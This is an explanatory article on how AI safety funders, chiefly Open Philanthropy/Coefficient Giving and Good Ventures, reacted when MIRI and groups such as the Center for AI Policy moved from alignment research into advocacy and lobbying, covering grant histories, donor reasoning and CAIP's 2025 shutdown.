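# How donors responded when AI alignment research groups turned to advocacy

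## Which alignment research groups took up advocacy, and who paid for them before?

AI alignment research is technical work on how to build AI systems, including ones far more capable than people, that reliably do what their designers intend. Much of it involves proving theorems about idealised reasoners or running experiments on neural networks. Advocacy is work that aims to change what the public or policymakers think or do about AI. It includes communication, policy proposals, briefings and lobbying, which is the attempt to influence specific legislation. US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do. Research and advocacy sometimes overlap. For example, a team that studies how governments could verify a halt to AI development is doing research, but the work counts as advocacy because its purpose is to get governments to act.

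A few funders recur in this history. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It investigates groups and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grant process, appointed recommenders decide how to divide money that comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Individual donors matter too, and in the best-documented case some of the largest made their money in cryptocurrency.

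### MIRI's change of strategy

That case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, turned to the alignment problem around 2003, and spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk. Open Philanthropy, in its write-up of a 2016 grant, said that MIRI began full-time technical research only in 2013. Before that, the organisation (then the Singularity Institute) had mostly written for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI's December 2025 appeal to donors nevertheless described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. By Open Philanthropy's dating, the research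 period lasted about ten years, so donors who remembered the earlier work could have seen the turn to advocacy as partly a return to it.

MIRI's research ran into trouble before the group turned to advocacy. In 2017 it had started a new, mostly unpublished programme to find foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by today's standard methods. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director Nate Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. He did not know whether the fault lay in the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the problem. Slow progress was part of the trouble, because he thought the field had to finish its work before human-level AI arrived. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the programme.

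MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting research on a smaller scale. It began moving into communication and governance work in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, set out the new strategy in January 2024. It had three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, communication to a broad audience, and a continuing research portfolio, which he expected to be a lower priority than the other two. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as the "new top priority".

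That December, MIRI (2024) told donors it had made the change because alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. The January update gave a second reason, that policy work had come to look less hopeless. The release of ChatGPT had changed the public conversation, and non-specialists had responded to warnings about extinction more sensibly than MIRI expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan he knew of.

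MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the same update, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage beyond the short term. She wanted technical work, ideally empirical, that would persuade government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, and she expected less from public communication based on philosophical argument. A donor who had been paying for research might well have reasoned the same way. The disagreement is partly about two factual questions, whether regulation could come soon enough to matter and whether a group of theorists had any particular talent for bringing it about.

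### Three other groups, and how far they were research groups first

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company, in 2022 to work on alignment. Its early work included research on interpretability, which tries to work out what is going on inside a neural network. People from Conjecture were behind ControlAI, a campaigning organisation whose head, Andrea Miotti, had worked on policy at the company. The research came before the advocacy, but Conjecture was a business with investors, and a separate organisation did the advocacy.

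The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022, combined research and advocacy almost from the start. It published machine-learning research and gave outside researchers access to computing power, and it kept its research programme running when it added advocacy. In May 2023 it released the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed. MIRI later listed the statement among the events that had changed its mind.

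Palisade Research fits the pattern least well because it had no long-standing alignment programme to give up. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on information security at Anthropic, founded it in 2023 both to study dangerous capabilities in AI systems, such as hacking, and to show the results to policymakers and the public.

MIRI is the best test of how research donors react when a group turns to advocacy. It had done research for a decade, and there are published records of who funded it and, in Open Philanthropy's case, why.

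### Who paid for MIRI's research

MIRI was small until 2016, spending $1.65 million in 2015. Its money came largely from individuals and a few foundations. The foundation of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, one of the larger early backers, gave about $1.6 million in all, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. In 2016 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000. MIRI (2016) announced this as the largest grant it had received, though one earlier contribution had been bigger.

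Open Philanthropy made that grant with strong reservations, after an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five papers or results. Four technical advisers, among them Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, took part in assessing them, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics. One of its programme officers, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up the combined output as roughly what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and it doubted, more tentatively, that the agenda would do much to reduce the risk even if it went well. (MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.)

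On those grounds Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap. But it had other reasons to give MIRI something. Few people were qualified to assess the research, so Open Philanthropy might have judged it wrongly. MIRI drew new people into the field, and it had described the alignment problem in detail when hardly anyone else was writing about it. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI deserved some payment for the great deal of staff time it had put into the review.

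One risk Open Philanthropy listed was the way MIRI communicated. It believed that MIRI was often "undiplomatic", and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of being associated with it. It thought more harm of this sort was possible. This was a side issue in 2016, when MIRI mainly did mathematics, but it would be harder to dismiss once communication became MIRI's core work.

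The next grant came sooner and was much larger. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The change was mainly due to one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy had reason to think outstanding. Open Philanthropy also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, because by then it had made several other grants in the area. It remained skeptical of the research on balance, but now saw a stronger case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

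Support then kept growing, with little new argument in public. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records $2,652,500 over two years, including an addition that November. It explains briefly that the pros and cons looked much as before and that a committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for its 2020 grant of $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the money still due from the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

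MIRI's announcement credited $1.46 million of the 2020 grant to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to fund some of Open Philanthropy's grants. In an update to Karnofsky (2019), *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Open Philanthropy said that it had dropped the partnership after prosecutors charged Delo, and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for all the grants concerned. They therefore funded all of MIRI's largest research grant, although the entry in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* still shows only $6,243,750, which matches the share MIRI had originally attributed to Open Philanthropy's main funders.

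Other funders added smaller sums in 2020. MIRI reported $903,000 from SFF that year and about $1.1 million from donors other than SFF and Open Philanthropy. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on existential risk, gave $300,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, gave $100,000.

MIRI received two large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021. An anonymous investor gave 3,001 units of MKR, a token that carries voting rights in a cryptocurrency project called MakerDAO. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, according to its announcement, *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The day before the announcement, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a surprise gift of 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159. Together the two gifts came to almost $20 million, which is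 more than Open Philanthropy has given MIRI over its whole history, a total MIRI put at $15.9 million in April 2026.

MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025. The announcement mentioned no other condition. MIRI's annual spending from 2019 to 2024 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest. One donor's gift could therefore cover roughly a third to a half of a typical year's costs, even after the research programme it was presumably meant for had shrunk. The biggest instalment became available in 2025, by which time MIRI was hiring for communication and governance.

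This is the main reason nobody learned much for several years about what MIRI's donors thought of its new direction. In December 2020 MIRI chose not to hold a winter fundraiser, partly because it already had strong support and partly because it wanted to make its case once its plans were more solid. Because of the gifts it received in 2021 and its lower spending on research, it didn't need to make that case in 2021, 2022 or 2023 either. Donors who had paid for mathematics could still have objected to MIRI spending its reserves on something else, but MIRI already had most of the money.

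### What MIRI did not know in 2024

MIRI had planned to hold its first formal fundraiser since 2019 at the end of 2024. It called this off because its spending was lower than expected, at a projected $5.6 million for the year, and its investments had done well in a rising stock market. MIRI expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years of the larger budgets it was planning.

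MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also support communication and policy work. It thought money might be easier to find, because the new case was simpler and less technical than the old one and far more people had now heard of the risk. If money proved harder to find, MIRI would have to change its plans drastically and scale back.

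What donors already knew gave them reasons for both views. Open Philanthropy had never been convinced by MIRI's research, so it had less to lose than most donors when MIRI did less of it, and it had given partly because of MIRI's early success in getting the alignment problem noticed. On the other hand, a funder that had worried about MIRI's manner in 2016 would now be paying for more of it, because MIRI had made bluntness a policy. Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, but it explained in its May 2024 communications strategy that it thought cautious political language could not win measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development.

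MIRI asked for donations and for potential donors' thoughts as an early sign of whether it could grow, though the appeal was a weak test of that. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum complained that MIRI's post gave few details of the year's work, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups. A member of MIRI's communications team replied that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and that donations were welcome but it would be reasonable to wait for a proper appeal the following year.

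## Why did the largest funder hold back from paying for advocacy?

Most of the money Open Philanthropy was known for giving away belonged to donors. Its staff could only recommend a grant, and a donor, usually Good Ventures, then decided whether to pay. Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. Good Ventures had no full-time staff and relied on the research of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

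A grant started when a member of Open Philanthropy's staff looked into a group and made a case for funding it. If the case passed an internal review, Open Philanthropy recommended the grant to Good Ventures. In the early days, the staff got approval by emailing Tuna. Later they made many of the decisions on their own. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, recalled that Good Ventures had almost never rejected a recommendation.

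If Good Ventures was the wrong donor, Open Philanthropy's staff could try others. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, wrote around the end of 2024 that it regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists about catastrophic risks. These donors turned down most of the funding opportunities they heard about, but he said Open Philanthropy had helped direct tens of millions of dollars of their money over the previous year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had dropped.

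A group that wanted money for advocacy therefore had to persuade both the staff and a donor, and if it failed, outsiders could rarely tell which had said no. The staff and the donors are also not clearly separate. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Moskovitz and Tuna as two of the four board members of the company whose staff investigate and recommend grants, and Tuna as the board's chair.

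### What Good Ventures changed in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. No whole programme would close, and the cuts came to less than 10% of any one focus area. It explained that fast expansion had stretched it too thin, and that its leaders wanted a smaller number of strategies that they believed in and had time for. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

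The announcement didn't list the areas Good Ventures was withdrawing from. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), and gave one example, research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Commenters added the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates. AI advocacy was not among these examples, so the withdrawal is not direct evidence that Good Ventures objected to it.

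The indirect evidence is better, and most of it comes from Moskovitz, who answered critics at length under Berger's post. He said that his energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money, and that grants used them up because he felt responsible for what he funded and other people held him responsible too. The cuts were in areas where he had little conviction and expected the most pain. He objected when readers reduced this to a fear of bad publicity, and once retracted a comment that they had read that way.

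One of Moskovitz's examples shows how this attitude could count against advocacy. In 2019 his foundation made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but local critics blamed him anyway, and a public clarification helped only a little. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker so that he could truthfully say he didn't control its choices. His team told him that critics wouldn't accept this, and he came to agree. Funding mathematics will probably bring a donor with that experience little trouble, but funding a public campaign is likely to bring more, because campaigns are meant to be noticed.

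The 2024 changes could also have hurt MIRI because of its ties to the rationality community, even if it had kept to mathematical research and never turned to advocacy. That community centres on LessWrong, which MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, also started, and it tries to judge each idea separately from whatever else its author believes. Habryka complained that Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted the community, so that a group could lose its funding for good AI safety work because of its other ideas or associations. Moskovitz accepted some of this. He said that he could not know every grantee, that he had first tried narrower cuts, and that "broad strokes" had turned out to be necessary. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the community, even if funding it seemed worthwhile on balance.

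Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. This gave staff a reason not to propose awkward grants, and Good Ventures would never have had to refuse a grant that staff didn't propose.

### What the staff thought advocacy could achieve

Muehlhauser's comments are the best evidence of how Open Philanthropy's staff judged advocacy on its merits. His view of the size of the danger is closer to MIRI's than one might expect. He has thought since 2010, from his own reading of the arguments, that if anyone builds superintelligence in anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or is severely disempowered, though he is more agnostic once he takes other people's views into account. He also thought people who hold a stronger version of this belief should argue for it loudly and repeatedly, because the greatest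 barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will.

Yet he described public argument as a small part of the work. He thought its effect would be limited while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy and AI failures had killed few people. Dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view, had produced most of the concrete progress he could point to, such as the network of government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies and the export controls on chips. He acknowledged that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of these people.

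Someone can consistently believe that political will is the main thing missing and that public argument is a small part of the remedy. But anyone who believes the first should be quite eager to find out what produces political will, and public argument is an obvious candidate. Muehlhauser's list of successes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because funders had mostly paid for quiet expert work, and one would expect most of the successes to come from it whether or not campaigning works. However, in 2024 MIRI had no track record of changing policy, and its own chief executive thought the attempt would very likely fail.

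Muehlhauser also gave a more general reason. Open Philanthropy was uncertain how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were most worrying, when they might arrive and what would help. It had therefore spent most of its AI money on developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than on work that "advocates for specific interventions". This comes closer than any other public statement by its staff to confirming that Open Philanthropy held back from advocacy, and the stated reason is unrelated to embarrassment or party politics.

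Open Philanthropy's own AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular measures, but they funded many people and groups to develop, debate and promote policy ideas, and these grantees sometimes promoted opposite policies. MIRI was a poor fit for this portfolio because it was confident about the danger and wanted one drastic measure, while Open Philanthropy was funding debate about which measures were wise.

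A second critic, who replied to Habryka on LessWrong and was less troubled by political caution than he was, made a more serious accusation, claiming to have seen Open Philanthropy try to restrain or block several efforts to explain the risks plainly to policymakers. The stated grounds were that the people involved were too inexperienced and could do harm. The critic named no cases, so the claim is hard to check, but did describe a real difficulty. People who had thought hard about the risks often had no policy experience, and people with policy experience often knew little about the risks. The critic thought Open Philanthropy had struck the wrong balance, but also that some of its gatekeeping had probably been useful and that it had become less obstructive over time.

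### Reputation and party politics

Habryka thought reputation explained Open Philanthropy's reluctance much more than merit did. In 2024 he wrote that it did not want to fund any policy work even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. He labelled the comment speculation about people with reasons to conceal their motives, but he was confident of the broad trend.

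Muehlhauser later confirmed a weaker version of Habryka's claim. He had first said that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre policy work to "several funders", and a reader asked whether the omission of Good Ventures was significant. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might change, but were far from what Habryka had described. Good Ventures funded groups that regularly dealt with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical knowledge in government.

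Both sides agree that Good Ventures had such a limit but disagree about how strict it was. Moskovitz's remarks suggest a motive besides party loyalty. He said the couple's national political work had made him anxious about retribution. He didn't connect this with AI policy, but a donor already worried about retribution over one political fight has reason to avoid another.

MIRI's message was not conservative, and nothing suggests that this limit applied to it directly. The limit mattered more for groups that hoped to lobby both parties, because they might worry that hiring or courting conservatives would cost them their main funder. Habryka called this a large negative incentive. Muehlhauser answered that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre groups working on catastrophic risks from AI, but that after years of searching his team had found only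 a few good enough to recommend. Habryka didn't believe this. He thought Open Philanthropy's earlier choices had cut it off from most of the people who could do the work.

An October 2025 addition to *An update from Good Ventures* relaxed the funder's restrictions on what it would support. Good Ventures was now open to research on the moral status of AI systems, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because by then it was working more with other donors.

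Legal limits are a much weaker explanation. The law restricts how private foundations can fund lobbying, but much of what MIRI wanted to do was public communication, and Coefficient Giving pays some of its grants through a 501(c)(4) organization, which can support lobbying.

### Who could not get Open Philanthropy's money?

The claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund MIRI comes from the same comment by Habryka. He listed MIRI among a dozen or so organisations that "could not get OP funding", and added a long list of individuals who had helped create the field. He acknowledged that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had directly or indirectly funded almost everyone he named, but his complaint was about what they could get in 2024. He explained that by "unable to get funding" he meant funding for the work these people considered most important.

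Neither side confirmed the claim about MIRI in these exchanges. Habryka did not say that MIRI had applied and been turned down, and Muehlhauser did not mention MIRI in his account of what his colleagues did and didn't fund. It isn't clear that MIRI had asked for funding, since the gifts it received in 2021 had left it with little need to.

Some of Habryka's other guesses now look wrong. He thought, with little confidence, that Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, probably couldn't get Open Philanthropy's money if it tried. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still funds it. Habryka also doubted that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, could get more money for things like its shared office. Coefficient Giving was one of FAR.AI's main funders in 2025, although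 that money may have been for something else. Both are mainly research groups, so his mistake about Redwood is weak evidence about MIRI's chances, but it is a reason not to treat his list as a record of refusals.

Muehlhauser warned against guessing why Open Philanthropy had declined to fund something. He wrote that it turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, and that most of the explanations he had heard for particular refusals were wrong. Often it thought the work was good but that another team or donor was better placed to fund it, or it had other priorities that quarter.

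He also rejected the idea that grantees had to be polite about AI companies. He thought the leading companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that his grantees criticized them too rarely. Some grantees regularly promoted policies that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose. A colleague collected examples of public criticism by staff and grantees. Habryka found the examples helpful, but he suspected that criticism of Moskovitz or Good Ventures would be treated differently.

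All this is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy was protecting AI companies. But it doesn't do much to answer a group like MIRI, which had difficulty because it wanted money for a public campaign to stop AI development. A funder can be happy for its grantees to criticize OpenAI and still not want to pay for such a campaign.

How much Good Ventures' reluctance mattered depended on how many other donors there were. Habryka estimated that about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his own team. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% up on the year before, and that the part from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled, to over $200 million. A rough calculation from these figures suggests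 that the 2024 total was probably around $650 million, with $100 million or less from other donors, so Good Ventures' share was about 85% or more in 2024 and about 80% in 2025.

This is somewhat below Habryka's figure, but his excluded grants that the other donors would have made without advice. He also accepted that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance. By either estimate, a group that Good Ventures wouldn't fund had lost access to most of the money.

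Habryka held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how centralized the funding had become. He said it had discouraged, and refused to fund, his projects to bring in more large donors. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if that was so, and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time. When the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began giving to the same causes, he had thought other large donors were arriving, but then FTX collapsed.

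### How much of the 2025 money went to policy and advocacy?

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum urging donors to pay for lobbying counted 158 grants that Coefficient Giving's fund for work on advanced AI made in 2025, and found only three for policy work. These went to the research organisation RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank), and Training for Good, for a policy fellowship.

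Three is too low. A commenter pointed out five more grants, each of over $1 million, and said there might be others. The recipients were the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and Global Shield, which campaigns on global catastrophic risks. The post's author conceded that searching the grants for the word "policy" had not been a robust method, and explained that the real aim had been to find grants to 501(c)(4) organizations. All the groups on the commenter's list seemed to be charities. (Open Philanthropy had made at least one large grant to a 501(c)(4) organization the year before, to Americans for Responsible Innovation.)

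That makes at least eight policy grants out of 158, or about 5%. Five of the eight went to groups that mainly do policy research, one paid for a fellowship, and another went to a journalism organisation. Only the grant to Global Shield was plainly for advocacy, and even that was about catastrophic risks in general. Think tanks also propose policies and brief officials, which count as advocacy in the broad sense, so the two categories overlap. But none of the eight grants went to a group that had given up technical alignment research for public campaigning.

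Counting grants is also a poor way to track money. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a copy of the grant record, lists a 2025 grant to the think tank of $11,510,081 over two years, enough to fund many small research projects. The public list is also incomplete. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a survey of funders in the field, relied on the same database and noted that the amount Coefficient Giving had given in unpublished grants was unknown. Calculating advocacy's share of the funding properly would require the amount and purpose of every grant, including the unpublished ones.

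The forum post compared the three policy grants with two much larger sums for research and training. According to the post, Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. If that figure is right, MATS received more than three times as much as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which fits Muehlhauser's statement that talent came first.

The other sum, FAR.AI's $30 million, is less useful for judging Coefficient Giving. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it combined 2025 commitments from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and an industry-backed AI safety fund. FAR.AI didn't say how much each committed. The money was also for policy work as well as technical research. FAR.AI planned to use part of it to start a technical governance division, which would work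 with policymakers and think tanks on ways to verify AI developers' safety claims. MIRI's governance researchers do similar work. The funding suggests that research groups could still attract institutional money for policy work if that work was technical and they kept their research going.

Another grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy, advises large donors and runs a fund open to the public. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, it described US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority that it had supported in 2025. This suggests that money was also short in advocacy more widely. Longview's view does not contradict Muehlhauser's comment that good proposals were lacking, because he was talking about right-of-centre groups.

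### What changed in 2026

Coefficient Giving's funding has grown since then, though mostly outside advocacy as far as its published totals show. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures cover technical safety, security and field-building but include no separate total for policy, so they can't show whether funding for advocacy rose or fell.

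In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave its US policy portfolio to Caleb Watney, who is hiring a team of grantmakers, operators and "policy entrepreneurs". Muehlhauser's team once spent almost no time advocating specific ideas. The new team may do more, since policy entrepreneurs usually try to get particular policies adopted. Muehlhauser, who helped recruit Watney, now focuses on AI governance and international policy, though his team may still make some US grants. Coefficient Giving has not announced that it will fund public campaigns like MIRI's, but Moskovitz has since given MIRI $10 million.

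## Did groups founded as advocates meet the same reluctance?

A funder that held back from supporting MIRI might have disliked advocacy, or it might have been willing to fund advocacy but not by a group of mathematicians who had taken it up late. MIRI's case alone can't show which. Groups that began as advocates help to separate these explanations because they had no research donors to disappoint. If they raised money easily, MIRI's switch to advocacy was probably the obstacle, but if they struggled too, funders probably had other reasons as well.

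The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is the most useful example because its director published a detailed account of its finances and the rejections it received.

### A lobbying group with a month's money left

CAIP launched in June 2023 with a team of volunteers and the sole aim of getting the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. It told policymakers openly that it was worried about human extinction. Its first money came from private donors and a grant programme called Lightspeed Grants. As a 501(c)(4) organization, it could lobby without limit, but its donors got no tax deduction.

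CAIP's main proposal was a model bill, first published in April 2024. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to undergo private safety audits, and would let a small government office block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. This stopped short of the halt that MIRI wanted. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, wrote in a May 2025 fundraising appeal that congressional staff responded to talk of a ban or pause with blank stares and soon ended the meeting.

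In just under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff, CAIP held 406 congressional meetings and 20 events. Green-Lowe said three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills. None of those bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He also said naming the offices would breach Washington norms, so donors had to take much of this on trust. A former employee who later wrote about CAIP's closure thought it had been building useful relationships, but admitted nobody really knew how much impact it had.

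Raising money had been easy in 2024. Green-Lowe recalled that several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. He spent about 80 hours finding a new employee, compared with about one hour raising that person's salary for a year. He sized his team accordingly, and it reached ten people in January 2025. Then CAIP's funding fell by more than half. By May it needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 in reserves. Green-Lowe warned that it would shut down unless it got more money within 30 days.

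CAIP had already sought funding, without success, from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and another AI safety funder, Macroscopic Ventures. It had also failed to get money from the funding platform Manifund, the blogger Scott Alexander, the donor JueYan Zhang and MIRI. MIRI probably didn't refuse because it disliked advocacy, since it was doing advocacy itself by then. It wasn't mainly a grantmaker, and it had its own expansion to pay for.

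Green-Lowe had five possible sources of funding left, including SFF, the Future of Life Institute (an advocacy group that also makes grants) and a public campaign on Manifund. He thought that even if all five gave generously, the money would barely cover the year. One person gave $10,000 after the appeal. Another reader was unwilling to give alone but would have joined a pact that paid out only if enough other people gave. That reader's reasoning was that lobbying depends on long relationships, so the money would be wasted if CAIP closed anyway.

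The appeal did not raise enough money. In June 2025 Green-Lowe could no longer pay any staff, and CAIP stopped work. He kept the corporation and the website in existence in case money came in later.

### The reasons funders gave

Green-Lowe published the email in which Open Philanthropy turned CAIP down, and it is unusually direct evidence that advocacy faced a higher standard. Open Philanthropy said it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) advocacy groups because political sensitivities and the lack of a tax deduction made donors scarce. It added that several groups were doing great work in AI safety advocacy, but there weren't enough donors to fund them all.

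Open Philanthropy also criticized CAIP in particular. It admired CAIP's policy ideas and gave it some credit for educating policymakers, but it doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record was too weak to justify a grant. It pointed out that an ordinary charity could do the things CAIP did best. CAIP therefore faced the higher bar for lobbying groups without, in Open Philanthropy's view, being especially good at lobbying.

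Other funders explained their decisions in less detail. Longview thought CAIP was doing good work, but its donors couldn't fund all the promising opportunities it had found in AI policy. Macroscopic Ventures gave no reasons. SFF had supported CAIP before. Of two people who reviewed CAIP's application for SFF, one said they had mainly deferred to people in Washington, and the other said they had preferred stronger US policy groups.

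The Long-Term Future Fund had sent a standard rejection in March 2024, when CAIP was by its own account popular with donors. One of the fund's managers, who had worked at CAIP, told Green-Lowe that political advocacy as a whole seemed unpromising. Another worried that CAIP was blurring the line between everyday AI failures and human extinction, and would give up candour for influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had been explicit about extinction. The second manager's worry was almost the opposite of the usual one about advocates, that they will embarrass their donors by being too blunt.

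Only the reply from the former CAIP employee at the Long-Term Future Fund rejected advocacy in general. Most of the others could have come from a funder that liked advocacy but preferred another group's work.

### Were the grantmakers biased toward research?

Green-Lowe had a different explanation, which he set out in seven posts. The series overview, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, summarizes his case that funders had overinvested in research. He estimated that US AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and he thought advocates should outnumber researchers. Research can produce a good policy, but somebody still has to draft it as law and persuade legislators to care. He listed eleven proposals from researchers, often years old, that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to decision-makers. He couldn't see why funders would keep paying for new ideas when these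 were going unused, so he looked at who the funders employed.

He used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to review the people who seemed to work on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He counted someone as a political expert if they had the equivalent of several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one role that involved persuading others to adopt a position. He counted people who nearly qualified as half an expert each, and those with about a year's experience from internships or side projects as 0.15.

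He found one clear political expert, five close calls and ten people with incidental experience, which came to 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 experts. He also counted 15 people whose background was mainly in research, and added half a researcher for each close call and for each of three people with incidental political experience, for a total of 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19. That is almost four researchers for every political expert, close to his estimate for the field as a whole.

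Green-Lowe argued that grantmakers understand and like work that resembles their own, and that many also know the researchers who apply to them. He thought written criteria would help. He had spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services, where applicants could see in advance how many points each result would earn. AI safety funders relied much more on judgment. The Long-Term Future Fund did score applications from −5 to +5, but each score was one person's overall impression. A grantmaker objected that advocates would chase any published target, for instance by booking hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings.

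The weights in Green-Lowe's census are arbitrary, and he counted recent graduates as researchers. He also left out SFF's anonymous recommenders, although SFF had backed several advocacy groups. But the shortage of political experience he found doesn't depend much on these choices, because only one of the 31 entries clearly met his standard for it. A few of the entries were posts that Longview had not yet filled.

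His causal claim is weaker. A funder that had decided for other reasons to concentrate on research would naturally hire researchers, and Open Philanthropy's staff had given such reasons, chiefly uncertainty about which policies would help. The census also doesn't easily explain why CAIP's income collapsed when it did. The grantmakers were presumably just as academic in 2024, when CAIP could raise enough for a salary in an hour.

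Habryka, who had criticized Open Philanthropy on other grounds, defended it on this point. He said its relevant teams had only about ten people, who already had to meet many other requirements, so also requiring long policy experience was an "incredibly high bar". He added that Open Philanthropy could get that knowledge from outside, since it had more or less co-founded CSET, a Washington think tank, and talked regularly with people at RAND. Green-Lowe answered this kind of point by saying that many outside advisers were quite junior, and that grantmakers did not have to follow their advice or explain why they hadn't.

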